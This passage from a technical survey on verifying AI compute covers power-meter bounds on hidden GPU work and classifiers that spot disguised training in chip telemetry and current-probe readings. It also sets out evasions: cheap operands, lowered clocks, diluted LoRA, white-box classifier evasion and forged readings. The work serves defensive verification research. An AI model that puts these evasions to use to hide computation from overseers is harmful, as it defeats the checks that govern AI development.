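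Monfared and colleagues propose making the answer depend on small rounding differences characteristic of each GPU model. This would expose a substitute of a different model but not another H100 answering for the one under test, which they accept. A verifier who needs to account for every chip could challenge all the declared chips at once, so that the operator would need a spare, undeclared chip to answer for a busy one. Every declared service would have to stop during the challenge, but for the matrix task the interruption would last only about a tenth of a second.

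A deadline, like the time floor, fails if the operator knows a faster way to do the task. Ivanov and colleagues' hand-tuned checksum was around 230% faster than a version written in NVIDIA's intermediate language and optimised by its standard tools. If the verifier had based the deadline on the standard version, an operator with the faster code could have used more than half the permitted time for hidden work. The operator could also secretly raise the clock speed. An increase of 0.5% would cut the average time for the checksum with one added instruction to 0.4952 seconds, which meets the deadline.

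## How much hidden work a power meter can exclude

An operator can pause hidden work while a challenge runs, but hidden work always uses energy, which a power meter can record continuously without interrupting the declared work. To turn the readings into a limit on hidden work, the verifier needs to know how much energy each operation took, and the operator largely controls that. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit for an NVIDIA A100 with a trusted meter. If the verifier knows only the energy used, the declared work and its number format, the limit can exceed the chip's entire capacity in that format.

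### One reading, many explanations

They model a chip's power at time $t$ as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t).$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation, and $P_0$ is the overhead, the power the chip draws even when it does no arithmetic. A convenient unit for $r$ is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses 100 watts for arithmetic, in addition to $P_0$.

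The meter measures only $P$. Suppose it reads 280 watts and the overhead is 60 watts, which leaves 220 watts for computation. If each operation takes 2.2 pJ, the chip is doing 100 trillion operations per second. If each takes 1.1 pJ, it is doing 200 trillion. Both cases give the same reading, so a more accurate meter or a longer recording would not distinguish them. Kimpson et al. assume a perfect meter throughout.

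They also use only the total energy over the observation window. Their model lets $r$ and $P_0$ change at any moment within their ranges, so the shape of the power trace gives no further information about the total number of operations. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily, and the researchers expect that a verifier could learn more from the trace by modelling those constraints.

### Four influences on the energy per operation

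Dividing a chip's switching power by its operation rate cancels the clock frequency and leaves

$$r = \alpha\,\frac{C}{N_{\text{op}}}\,V^2,$$

where $N_{\text{op}}$ is the number of operations per clock cycle and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier power formula. The number format and the location of the data affect $C/N_{\text{op}}$, the operand values affect $\alpha$, and the clock speed affects $r$ only through the voltage $V$ that it requires.

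Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, changing only the format changed this energy by a factor of 13.5, with 8-bit integers using the least and 32-bit numbers the most.

Operand values changed energy use by a factor of 1.88. Circuits use energy when bits flip, so multiplying zeros takes little. The researchers also built matrices from two complementary bit patterns, so every input bit flipped each time the chip loaded a new number, but these used about as much energy as ordinary random numbers. Bhalachandra and colleagues had already suggested that bit flips caused the differences they saw on an A100. The effect is not limited to that chip, since Gregersen and colleagues repeated some of their operand tests on three other NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*.

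Data location made a difference of only 4%, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number it fetches many times. Other work reuses each number much less. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy use of inference on an H100, assumes 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit read from main memory. On those figures, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, as much as 360 operations. A model that generates text for one user does two operations per weight, so the fetch adds about 93 pJ to each operation. When 64 users share the fetch, it adds only 1.5 pJ per operation. The energy per operation of declared inference could therefore vary far more than that of the matrix multiplications in these tests, and Kimpson and his co-authors expect data location to matter much more for memory-bound work.

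They could not measure the effect of voltage because their cluster did not let them set the clock. They assume a factor of about 1.5, since supply voltages vary by roughly 10% in either direction and $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that GPU makers let users choose a clock speed but not a voltage, so an operator normally lowers the voltage by slowing the chip. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that the voltage of recent NVIDIA chips barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum. Slowing a chip slightly from its top speed can therefore save a lot of energy per operation, but slowing it further saves little more.

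### Deriving the bound

The calculation assumes that nobody has falsified the meter's readings and that the declared work ran. It also assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared number format by other means, because the meter cannot do so.

Let $C_{\text{dec}}$ be the number of declared operations and $C_{\text{hid}}$ the number of hidden ones. The energy used in the window is

$$E = r_{\text{dec}}C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{hid}}C_{\text{hid}} + E_0,$$

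where $E_0$ is the overhead energy. The verifier doesn't know what the declared operations cost, only that an honest operator's cost lies between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$. To avoid accusing an honest operator whose work was expensive, it can raise an alarm only if

$$E > r_{\text{hi}}C_{\text{dec}} + E_{0,\text{hi}},$$

where $E_{0,\text{hi}}$ is the highest plausible overhead. A low reading is no cause for alarm, since hidden work only adds energy.

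A dishonest operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at $r_{\text{lo}}$, and keeps the overhead low. It can then spend the energy it has saved on hidden work. If $\Delta E_0$ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy, and $r_{\text{hid}}$ now stands for the cheapest possible hidden operation, the most it can hide is

$$C_{\text{hid}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}}.$$

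Dividing by the chip's capacity in the declared format, $F_{\text{dec}}T$, expresses this as a share of a full machine:

$$\beta_{\text{en}}(h) = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{hid}}F_{\text{dec}}},$$

where $h$ is the declared utilisation and $\Delta P_0$ is the range of overhead power. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the capacity limit applies as well. Kimpson and colleagues call the smaller of the two limits the *relaxed bound*:

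$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\beta_{\text{en}}(h),\; (1-h)\gamma\right].$$

The bound $\beta$ is "relaxed" because it sets every unknown to the value that suits the operator best, even if no real run could combine those values. Under the stated assumptions, the true maximum is at most $\beta$ and may be lower.

For declared work in 16-bit and hidden work in 8-bit, the A100 values are $r_{\text{lo}} = 1.10$ pJ, $r_{\text{hi}} = 2.19$ pJ, $r_{\text{hid}} = 0.51$ pJ, $\Delta P_0 = 41.2$ watts, $F_{\text{dec}} = 312$ trillion operations per second and $\gamma = 2$. The energy limit is then about $2.14h + 0.26$.

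| Declared utilisation $h$ | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Relaxed bound $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The energy limit rises with utilisation because more declared work gives the operator more energy to misstate, while the capacity limit falls because less time remains for hidden work. The two limits cross at 42% utilisation, where $\beta$ reaches its maximum of 1.16.

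At that point the declared work runs at an average of 131 trillion operations per second. An honest operator could draw 287 watts for this work, but it can be done using only 144, which leaves 143 watts for hidden work. Adding the 41 watts of uncertain overhead gives 184 watts, enough for 361 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 0.51 pJ each. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak and nearly three times the declared work.

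Above 42% utilisation, the meter adds nothing to what the verifier can work out from the length of the window and the chip's published speed. It is most useful for lightly used chips. At 20% utilisation, similar to the figures in some of the 2026 training reports, it cuts the limit on hidden work from 1.60 to 0.69.

### The three measurements

Three experiments on one A100 supplied the energy values. The first measured the energy of declared work by repeatedly multiplying 2048 × 2048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds at a time, in 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of operand and two data locations. To vary the location, the experiment either reused one pair of matrices small enough for the chip's cache or rotated through eight pairs, which forced the chip to fetch them from main memory. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ across all formats, but only from 1.10 to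 2.19 pJ in the 16-bit format, so confirming the format greatly narrows the range.

To estimate the overhead, they recorded the idle chip's power in five states, from cold to just after heavy work. It varied from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, a range of 33.3 watts, which grew to 41.2 watts after allowing 5% for meter error in each direction. The peak was brief, and the reading fell to 76.5 watts over five consecutive measurements. They kept the peak because an operator could leave a chip in that state and a verifier couldn't tell from the meter. Using the median reading for each state would have given a range of 23.9 watts before any allowance for meter error. For windows of hours or days, a verifier could probably justify a figure closer to 23.9 watts.

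The third experiment measured how much energy hidden work adds. In each ten-second window, the chip spent 30% of the time on the same declared 16-bit multiplications, then did a varying number of hidden ones on matrices of zeros, and idled for the rest. The total energy rose almost exactly linearly with the number of hidden operations. The slope was 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. The bound uses the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

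The slope matters because the chip draws overhead power whether or not it does hidden work. Dividing a hidden job's total energy by its number of operations would have included that overhead, overestimating the energy per operation by 0.26 to 0.39 pJ. The verifier would then have underestimated how many hidden operations the operator could run.

If the hidden work must also be in 16-bit, the maximum $\beta$ falls to 0.66. The 8-bit figure drops from 1.16 to 0.91 if we use the speeds that the researchers' code reached instead of NVIDIA's published peak speeds, but the published peaks are the safer basis.

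### Hiding work behind a matched energy reading

The 1.16 figure is a theoretical ceiling. To measure how much work a real chip could hide from the meter, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run did a set number of 16-bit multiplications on operands that take more energy to multiply, then idled. The dishonest run did the same number on operands that take less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. A dishonest run passed the meter's test if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

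At 10% declared utilisation, the honest runs used an average of 1,291 joules. The dishonest runs used an average of 1,279 joules, even though they also did about 35,000 hidden multiplications, equivalent to 0.19 of a machine's capacity. The hidden work rose to 0.29 of a machine's capacity at 15% utilisation and 0.41 at 21.6%, where it was almost twice the declared work. At 21.6%, the dishonest run that used the most energy only just stayed below the alarm threshold, by less than 1% of the honest average.

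At 21.6% utilisation the theoretical ceiling is 0.72, so the test reached a little over half of it. Each high-energy declared operation used 1.02 pJ more than a low-energy one, and each hidden operation took 0.54 pJ, so the saved energy alone explains the result: $0.216 \times 1.02 / 0.54 = 0.41$. Most of the remaining gap is the 0.26 that the ceiling adds for uncertain overhead, which this test did not use. The honest run also reached the card's power limit, which held down its energy use and left less for the dishonest run to match.

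Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the most work an A100 operator can hide from a meter, when the verifier has also checked the format, is between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine's worth. They demonstrated the lower figure and calculated the upper one. An operator may not be able to hide that much *useful* work, because the hidden operations in the test used only about as much energy as multiplying zeros. In a later experiment, operations in part of a real language model took at least 2.53 pJ each. At that energy per operation, the same saved energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 of a machine's worth of work.

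### Adding conditions

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Change in the calculation | Maximum $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format checked | Declared work takes 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-executed, with clock and data location known | Uncertainty in that cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
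| Hidden work resembles one of two measured transformer configurations | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Chip never in its cold idle state | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses with its actual operands, so the operator can no longer overstate that energy by misreporting the data. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chip differs from the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2% to 3%. They therefore assume an uncertainty of 0.05 pJ, but they did not test other chip models, firmware or cooling systems. With the 0.2 pJ they suggest for chips from different vendors, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

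The operator might also run a more efficient program than the one it hands over. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication for NVIDIA's B200 that used 5.5% less energy than the default in PyTorch, a standard AI software library. They did this mainly by reducing data movement, whose share of the energy fell from 17.9% to 12.6%. A saving of 5.5% on a 2-picojoule (pJ) operation is 0.11 pJ, more than twice the uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues assume. Entering 0.11 pJ in their formula raises the bound from 0.34 to 0.43.

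An unknown clock speed weakens the bound far more. Suppose the verifier re-executes the declared work and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. If the operator ran its own chip at a lower clock speed and voltage, and the factor of 1.5 is right, the same work might have taken only 1.46 pJ. The uncertainty is then 0.73 pJ, two-thirds of what it was before re-execution, and the bound falls only from 1.16 to about 1. Almost all the benefit of re-execution therefore depends on observing the clock speed, and Kimpson and his co-authors say that no method of observing it is ready to deploy. The chip could report its clock speed through protected hardware, the facility could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might pick it up, since a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches. A verifier who knew the clock speed could look up the voltage.

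The next condition lowers the bound by the largest factor, but it is an assumption about what the operator wants. For the hidden work in the same ten-second test, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text with its weights converted to 8-bit integers. Two configurations, which differed in how much of the work was attention, used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. Someone secretly running a language model would probably use about this much energy per operation, but the two measurements don't prove that all useful work uses as much. Without re-execution, this assumption would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.40 by the same formula. For a verifier who cannot observe the clock, it lowers the bound more than re-execution does.

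The last condition excludes cold readings, because a chip in use throughout the window is never cold. This raises the lowest idle power from 62.9 to 73.4 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly through a trusted channel, only meter error would remain and the bound would fall to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where the hidden work is in 16-bit, on the grounds that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. With re-execution, this lowers the figure from 0.34 to 0.23. The assumption may not hold for newer chips, given the 4-bit training in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*.

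If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 A100s could hide a maximum of 1.16 of a machine, the cluster could do 10²⁶ hidden operations, the former US reporting threshold, in about 32 days. If the maximum were 0.059, it would need about 21 months. A verifier who met every condition could therefore rule out a quick violation at that scale, but not one spread over 21 months or more.

### Beyond one A100

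The figures come from one GPU model on one cluster, and other chips may give quite different results. If a newer chip's fastest format ran at four times its 16-bit speed, the maximum $\beta$ would rise from 1.16 to 1.56, even if hidden operations used no less energy than on the A100.

The unmeasured voltage also affects the published bound of 1.16. The chip chose its own clock during the first experiment and stayed within 3% of a constant speed, but a dishonest operator could slow it much more. If that cut the minimum energy of both declared and hidden operations by a third, the bound would rise to about 1.5. The published bound is therefore safe only for chips that run near the clock speeds in the experiments.

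The researchers also read the energy from the A100's own counter, which they could trust because nobody in the experiment had a reason to falsify its readings. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter, so they took the 5% allowance from the documentation for much older GPUs. An inspector's meter on the power feed would also record losses in the power supply and the energy used for cooling. Both would make the overhead less certain and raise $\beta$.

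Nobody has yet worked out the bound for many chips. The operator can choose how to divide the declared work between them, and a shared meter can allow more hidden work. Suppose that one A100's declared work uses half its capacity and a second is declared idle. With a meter on each chip, hidden work is limited to 1.00 of a machine on the first and 0.26 on the second, or 1.26 in total. With one meter for both, the operator can use energy saved on the first chip to run hidden work on the second, and the limit rises to 1.59. Baker and colleagues note, however, that precise readings for individual chips might require redesigned servers with a sensor between each chip and its power supply, whereas a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre.

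### Estimating operations directly from power

In 2025, Baker and colleagues had proposed using power to estimate the total number of operations. The verifier multiplies the measured power by the chip's energy efficiency at each moment and adds up the results:

$$\text{total operations} = \int P(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt,$$

where $\eta$ is the number of operations per joule. The verifier would infer $\eta$ from other evidence, such as the chip's temperature, its cooling and wear, measurements on reference chips and perhaps magnetic readings. It would then check whether the declared work accounts for the total.

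They recognised that efficiency depends on the workload, number format, clock and other factors, but thought it might be possible to model it with small errors for any given workload. One approach assumes that the operator runs its chips as fast as power and temperature allow. The later experiments show how much the estimate depends on knowing the workload. A chip that spends 240 watts on computation performs 120 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each, but 470 trillion at 0.51 pJ. If a cautious verifier assumed 0.51 pJ, an honest operator whose chip used 2 pJ per operation would have to explain 350 trillion operations per second that never happened, while a verifier who assumed 2 pJ could miss that many real ones.

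Baker and colleagues suggest instead listing the workloads that could explain a power reading. The reading might be consistent with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving users, and the operator would have to produce the results of one of them. They also found a way to abuse this. In their example, one server could do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server could do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could claim 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but secretly do 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. This would produce the claimed results and leave 200 operations for hidden work. They propose rejecting inefficient combinations, since an honest operator would have no reason to choose them.

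Hidden work is also harder to exclude during training, because the meter registers recomputed operations but the standard operation count for a model omits them. The verifier would have to cap recomputation, and an operator who recomputed less than the cap allowed could use the difference for hidden work. Banning recomputation would close this gap but make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so it avoids this problem.

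Liu and colleagues have since shown that energy models can be accurate when nobody is trying to distort the results. On the B200, a model that assigned a fixed energy to every operation had an average error of 5.9% and errors of up to 25%. Their own model, which accounts for voltage and for each route data can take through the chip, had an average error of 0.69%. But it calculates energy from known work, and the verifier has the reverse problem of inferring unknown work from energy. The model also needs detailed activity counts from the chip's own counters, which the operator could falsify.

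## Recognising training from chip-level signals

Power measurements give only a loose limit on how much hidden work a chip did, but how its power draw varies from moment to moment can indicate what kind of work it was. Two 2026 studies tried to recognise training this way. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings, taken once a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second from a probe on the supply cables.

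### The mark of a training step

Suppose an H200 trains a model with 8 billion weights on eight sequences of 512 tokens at a time, the batch that Gargiulo and Kulp used for Llama 3.1 8B. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each of the 4,096 tokens, or 66 trillion operations, and the backward pass takes twice as many. At a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, the forward pass lasts at least 66 milliseconds and the backward pass at least 133 milliseconds.

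Memory bandwidth sets the minimum time for the optimiser step. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. If all values are stored in 16 bits, the step reads eight bytes per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes six. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 112 gigabytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds to move at 4.8 terabytes per second. The matrix units are almost idle during this time. The cycle then repeats with the next batch.

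The probe measures only changes in current, so the dip during the optimiser step is a drop in the size of the fluctuations. Average power may fall much less. Almost all the fluctuation was below 20 kilohertz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

Average load is a much weaker sign of training than the pattern of load over time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 borderline non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had an operational intensity within the training range. Prefill could match training's intensity almost exactly. A classifier therefore has to use the pattern.

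### Two-stage random forests

A decision tree labels a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the current repeats more than twice a second. A *random forest* combines the votes of hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of labelled examples.

Both studies use two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. A single forest with three labels could label a workload non-AI even when AI work was more likely overall, for example if it gave training 35%, inference 25% and non-AI work 40%.

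The forests take *features* as input, which are numbers that summarise a stretch of readings. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 of them, including the average and spread of each reading, how closely power matches its own value a few seconds earlier, and how soon memory use levels off. Their second forest leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an operator cannot disguise training as inference just by matching the average power of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp use 30 features, none of which depends on the strength of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies, and eight describe their pattern in time, such as how often they repeat and the share of quiet periods.

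Security researchers had already used similar methods to find covert cryptocurrency mining. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detected mining on hijacked GPUs from their magnetic leakage. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2019 work by Gangwal and colleagues, who detected mining from processors' performance counters and predicted that a miner could hide by mining less, which would reduce profit. A miner who gives up most of the profit has little reason to continue, but a state that wants a forbidden model might accept a large loss of speed.

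### Detection from on-chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included 867 of training, almost half of them disguised, and 352 of inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, mining and idle chips.

Across the whole collection, the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy in 30-second windows. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. But the 98.2% includes disguises that the classifier had labelled examples of, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new disguise.

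The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, refitting the classifier after each round. Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected that family every time. To estimate how well it would detect an unfamiliar disguise, they fitted the classifier without each family in turn, then tested it on that family. Average detection was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. Detection was below 90% for five families.

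| Disguise | Classifier fitted only to ordinary work | Classifier fitted to the other disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Training at low utilisation | 11% | 59% |
| Automatically controlled utilisation | 0% | 80% |
| Training diluted with inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| White-box full fine-tuning | Not tested | 87% |
| White-box LoRA, diluted | Not tested | 43% |

In the two *white-box* families, the evader could study the previous round's classifier and adapt to it. The 43% for LoRA is a rough estimate because it comes from only three variants.

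Rahman and Tajdari compare white-box evasion to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, and call it a disaster scenario. A forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, disagrees. It argues that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector before accepting its results, so the operator would know how it worked without stealing anything. The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the measurement times secret. The two white-box results are therefore more relevant to a treaty between rivals than the 98.2% figure.

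When an evader spread training over several GPUs, the classifier still detected at least 99.6% of this work, even with the family left out, probably because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The largest tests used eight GPUs in one machine.

### Transfer between GPU types

An inspector may need to monitor a chip for which no labelled recordings exist. Rahman and Tajdari tested this case by leaving out each of nine GPU models in turn and fitting the classifier to the other eight. It scored 100% on eight of the left-out models and at least 99.4% on the ninth, the B200.

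These scores are higher than when the classifier was fitted and tested on a single GPU model. On the laptop chip, its accuracy was 100% when fitted to examples from the other chips and 95% when fitted to examples from the laptop chip itself. This is probably because many of the programs ran on several GPUs, so the examples from eight models included most of the programs run on the ninth. The test is therefore evidence that the classifier works on new hardware running familiar programs, but not that it works when both the hardware and the programs are new.

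The variety of GPUs in the examples also affects accuracy. A classifier fitted to one data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one fitted to a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

### Detection from a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200. They recorded each of 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and *gradient accumulation*, which processes several batches before each optimiser step. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

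The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its examples, compared with 55% for always choosing the most common label. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over whole prompts, as in prefill, with the same batch size as training. The test is demanding because these passes closely resemble the first part of a training step, but it leaves out decode, which takes up much of a real chatbot's time.

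They then recorded four disguises, ten times on each model, for another 680 recordings. One splits the optimiser step into small pieces separated by inference, another throttles training, a third dilutes real training steps with decoy inference, and the fourth dilutes LoRA in the same way. The detection ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models. Throughput loss is the reduction in training tokens per second compared with full fine-tuning, measured on four models.

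| Disguise | No disguises among the examples | The other three disguises among the examples | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided optimiser step | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The interval of 48% to 88% is wide because detection rates differed greatly between models. With 17 models, it implies a standard deviation across models of about 40 percentage points, so the classifier must have detected the disguise almost always on some models and almost never on others. An operator who could test the disguise on several models beforehand might therefore evade detection more often than the average suggests.

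Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the optimiser step takes up only about 1% of the recording, while the features describe all five seconds. The added rule looks for the step directly. If $e$ is the strength of the current's fluctuations and $\bar{e}_{20}$ is its average over 20 milliseconds, the depth of the deepest dip is

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\min \bar{e}_{20}}{\text{median}(e)}.$$

A steady signal gives a dip depth near 0, and the median for diluted LoRA was 0.68. An idle pause also causes a dip, but high-frequency noise dominates the signal during the pause. The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training only if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the fluctuation during the dip is below 10 kilohertz. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the lowest depth threshold that relabelled none of their ordinary inference and non-AI recordings. This threshold was 0.32 for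 the classifier fitted to the other disguises.

This choice guarantees no extra false alarms on the recordings used to set the threshold, but some occurred on held-out recordings. The rule was also designed in response to diluted LoRA, so the 98% figure does not measure how well the detector would handle an unanticipated disguise.

The loss of throughput would slow an evader but might not stop it. A 28% loss makes training take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take 3.3 times as long, enough to stretch a three-month run to about ten months. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* points out that actors without a commercial motive can pay and wait. For LoRA, the table understates the slowdown from dilution because it uses full fine-tuning as the comparison, and undisguised LoRA is usually much faster.

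### The same classifiers on new recordings

Kimpson tested how well this method works on other recordings. He fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data, one with the disguises and one without, and applied both to his own recordings of an H200.

Both forests recognised undisguised training every time and never mistook decode for training. The forest trained without examples of disguised training wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prefill windows, but it missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the chip without either pausing. The forest trained with such examples caught that run but flagged every prefill window as training, which makes it useless for monitoring a server that does prefill.

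The comparison is imperfect. Kimpson recorded at about a fiftieth of the original sampling rate, without the same filtering, and used a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. His version of the method also reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. Still, an inspector would face similar differences in equipment and workload, and neither failure was apparent from high accuracy on one collection.

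Fitting a classifier to the monitored chip worked much better. Kimpson gave a forest labelled examples of declared work and training from his own GPU, then tested it on each type of disguise after leaving that type out of the examples. The forest detected every window of training in most disguises. The exception was training with irregular step times, where it detected 76% of windows in the worst run. But a verifier would have to run training on the operator's chip to obtain such examples. One-class detection avoids this by using only recordings of declared work.

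### Speed versus variety

A faster probe can detect events that once-a-second readings mostly average away, such as the optimiser step in the diluted LoRA recordings, which lasted about 50 milliseconds. Even ordinary training can leave little trace in slow readings. When Kimpson and colleagues measured the power draw of a fully loaded A100, the training cycle changed it by only about 0.4%. The cycle is clearer when many chips alternate between computing and communicating, as they do in a large facility.

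Gargiulo and Kulp cut the probe's sampling rate 256-fold, from about ten million readings a second to about 38,000, and accuracy on ordinary work fell only from 97% to 95%. They did not report whether the disguises remained as easy to detect at the lower rate.

Gargiulo and Kulp argue that the faster probe makes evasion substantially harder, comparing their results for diluted LoRA with the 43% from on-chip readings. The dip rule supports this, since it depends on an event too brief for readings taken once a second. But Rahman and Tajdari's evaders could study the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp's used fixed disguises. Without the dip rule, the faster probe's results range from 48% to 88%, and the lowest is only slightly above 43%.

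The probe is faster than on-chip readings but provides one signal instead of nine, so the verifier loses information about memory use and traffic between the GPU and its host. Kimpson notes that it also misses any current the card draws through its slot, because it clamps around the auxiliary supply cables. All the probe experiments so far used H200s, so nobody knows whether the results transfer to other GPU models. On-chip readings need no extra equipment and do not measurably slow the chip.

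### Forged telemetry

No classifier can find training in readings that the operator has forged or replayed from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three protections that their method needs:

- The monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the GPU.
- The hardware must sign each reading with its own key and include a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot substitute or replay old readings.
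- The machine must check the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator cannot replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

Monfared and colleagues report that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund proposal for follow-up work, acknowledges that an evader could forge the readings and proposes adding outside sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe.

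An outside power meter could expose crude forgeries of a GPU's power readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. Across 13 ordinary workloads, the GPU's reading predicted power at the wall with a typical error of 38 watts. This comparison would therefore expose an operator who reported an idle GPU during heavy training, but it might miss one who replayed readings from inference with similar power use.

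Power measurements at the plug also revealed activity that the GPU readings miss. Some disguises made the host processor work hard, raising the computer's power use outside the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### Does training have to leave this mark?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot remove the signature of training altogether. The backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy per token as inference, and the operator can only spread this energy out or train less.

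Even for ordinary training, the energy per token helps only if the verifier can count the tokens independently. A chip that trains on one million tokens could use the same energy as one that runs inference on three million, so a verifier who measures only energy can't tell them apart.

Low-rank updates, as in LoRA, weaken the signature further. In ordinary training, the backward pass carries the error back through each layer and calculates how to change that layer's weights, and these two steps take similar amounts of computation. LoRA leaves most weights unchanged, so it can skip most of the second step. This reduces total computation from about three times that of a forward pass to about two times.

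The optimiser step shrinks much more. If LoRA adds 40 million weights to the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, the minimum time for the step falls from 23 milliseconds to about 0.1. The steps in the diluted LoRA recordings lasted hundreds of times longer, so memory bandwidth alone cannot explain their length. Much of the time probably comes from software overhead, such as launching many small kernels. If so, the dip that raises detection to 98% is partly due to the experiment's software, and more efficient software might shorten it.

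LoRA restricts what the operator can achieve because it confines changes to a small set of added weights. It is much better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a frontier model from scratch. The weakest detection results therefore matter more for a rule that bans fine-tuning than for one aimed only at very large training runs.

Some training methods, such as *zeroth-order optimisation*, have no backward pass. The computer shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the model's error with a forward pass, then does the same in the opposite direction. It moves the weights towards whichever side gave the lower error. Each comparison provides very little information about how to adjust billions of weights, so training usually takes many more steps than it would with a backward pass.

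A training method without a backward pass would still have to change the weights. Reading and rewriting 8 billion 16-bit weights moves 32 gigabytes, which takes at least 6.7 milliseconds on an H200, and each training step does this several times. A probe might detect these pauses, but their pattern would differ from the backward pass and optimiser step in the classifiers' examples. Neither study tested such a method as a disguise, so the claim that training must leave a recognisable mark is supported only for training with a backward pass.

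A chip can also contribute to training without updating any weights. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser uses the scores to improve the model. Generating the answers is ordinary inference and can run on different chips from those that update the weights. A classifier would correctly label those chips as running inference, because their signals do not depend on whether the answers go to a user or back into training.

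## Recognising training from a facility's power

A single meter on a data centre's supply records only the building's total power, but a large training run can still be visible in that total because its chips raise and lower their power draw together.

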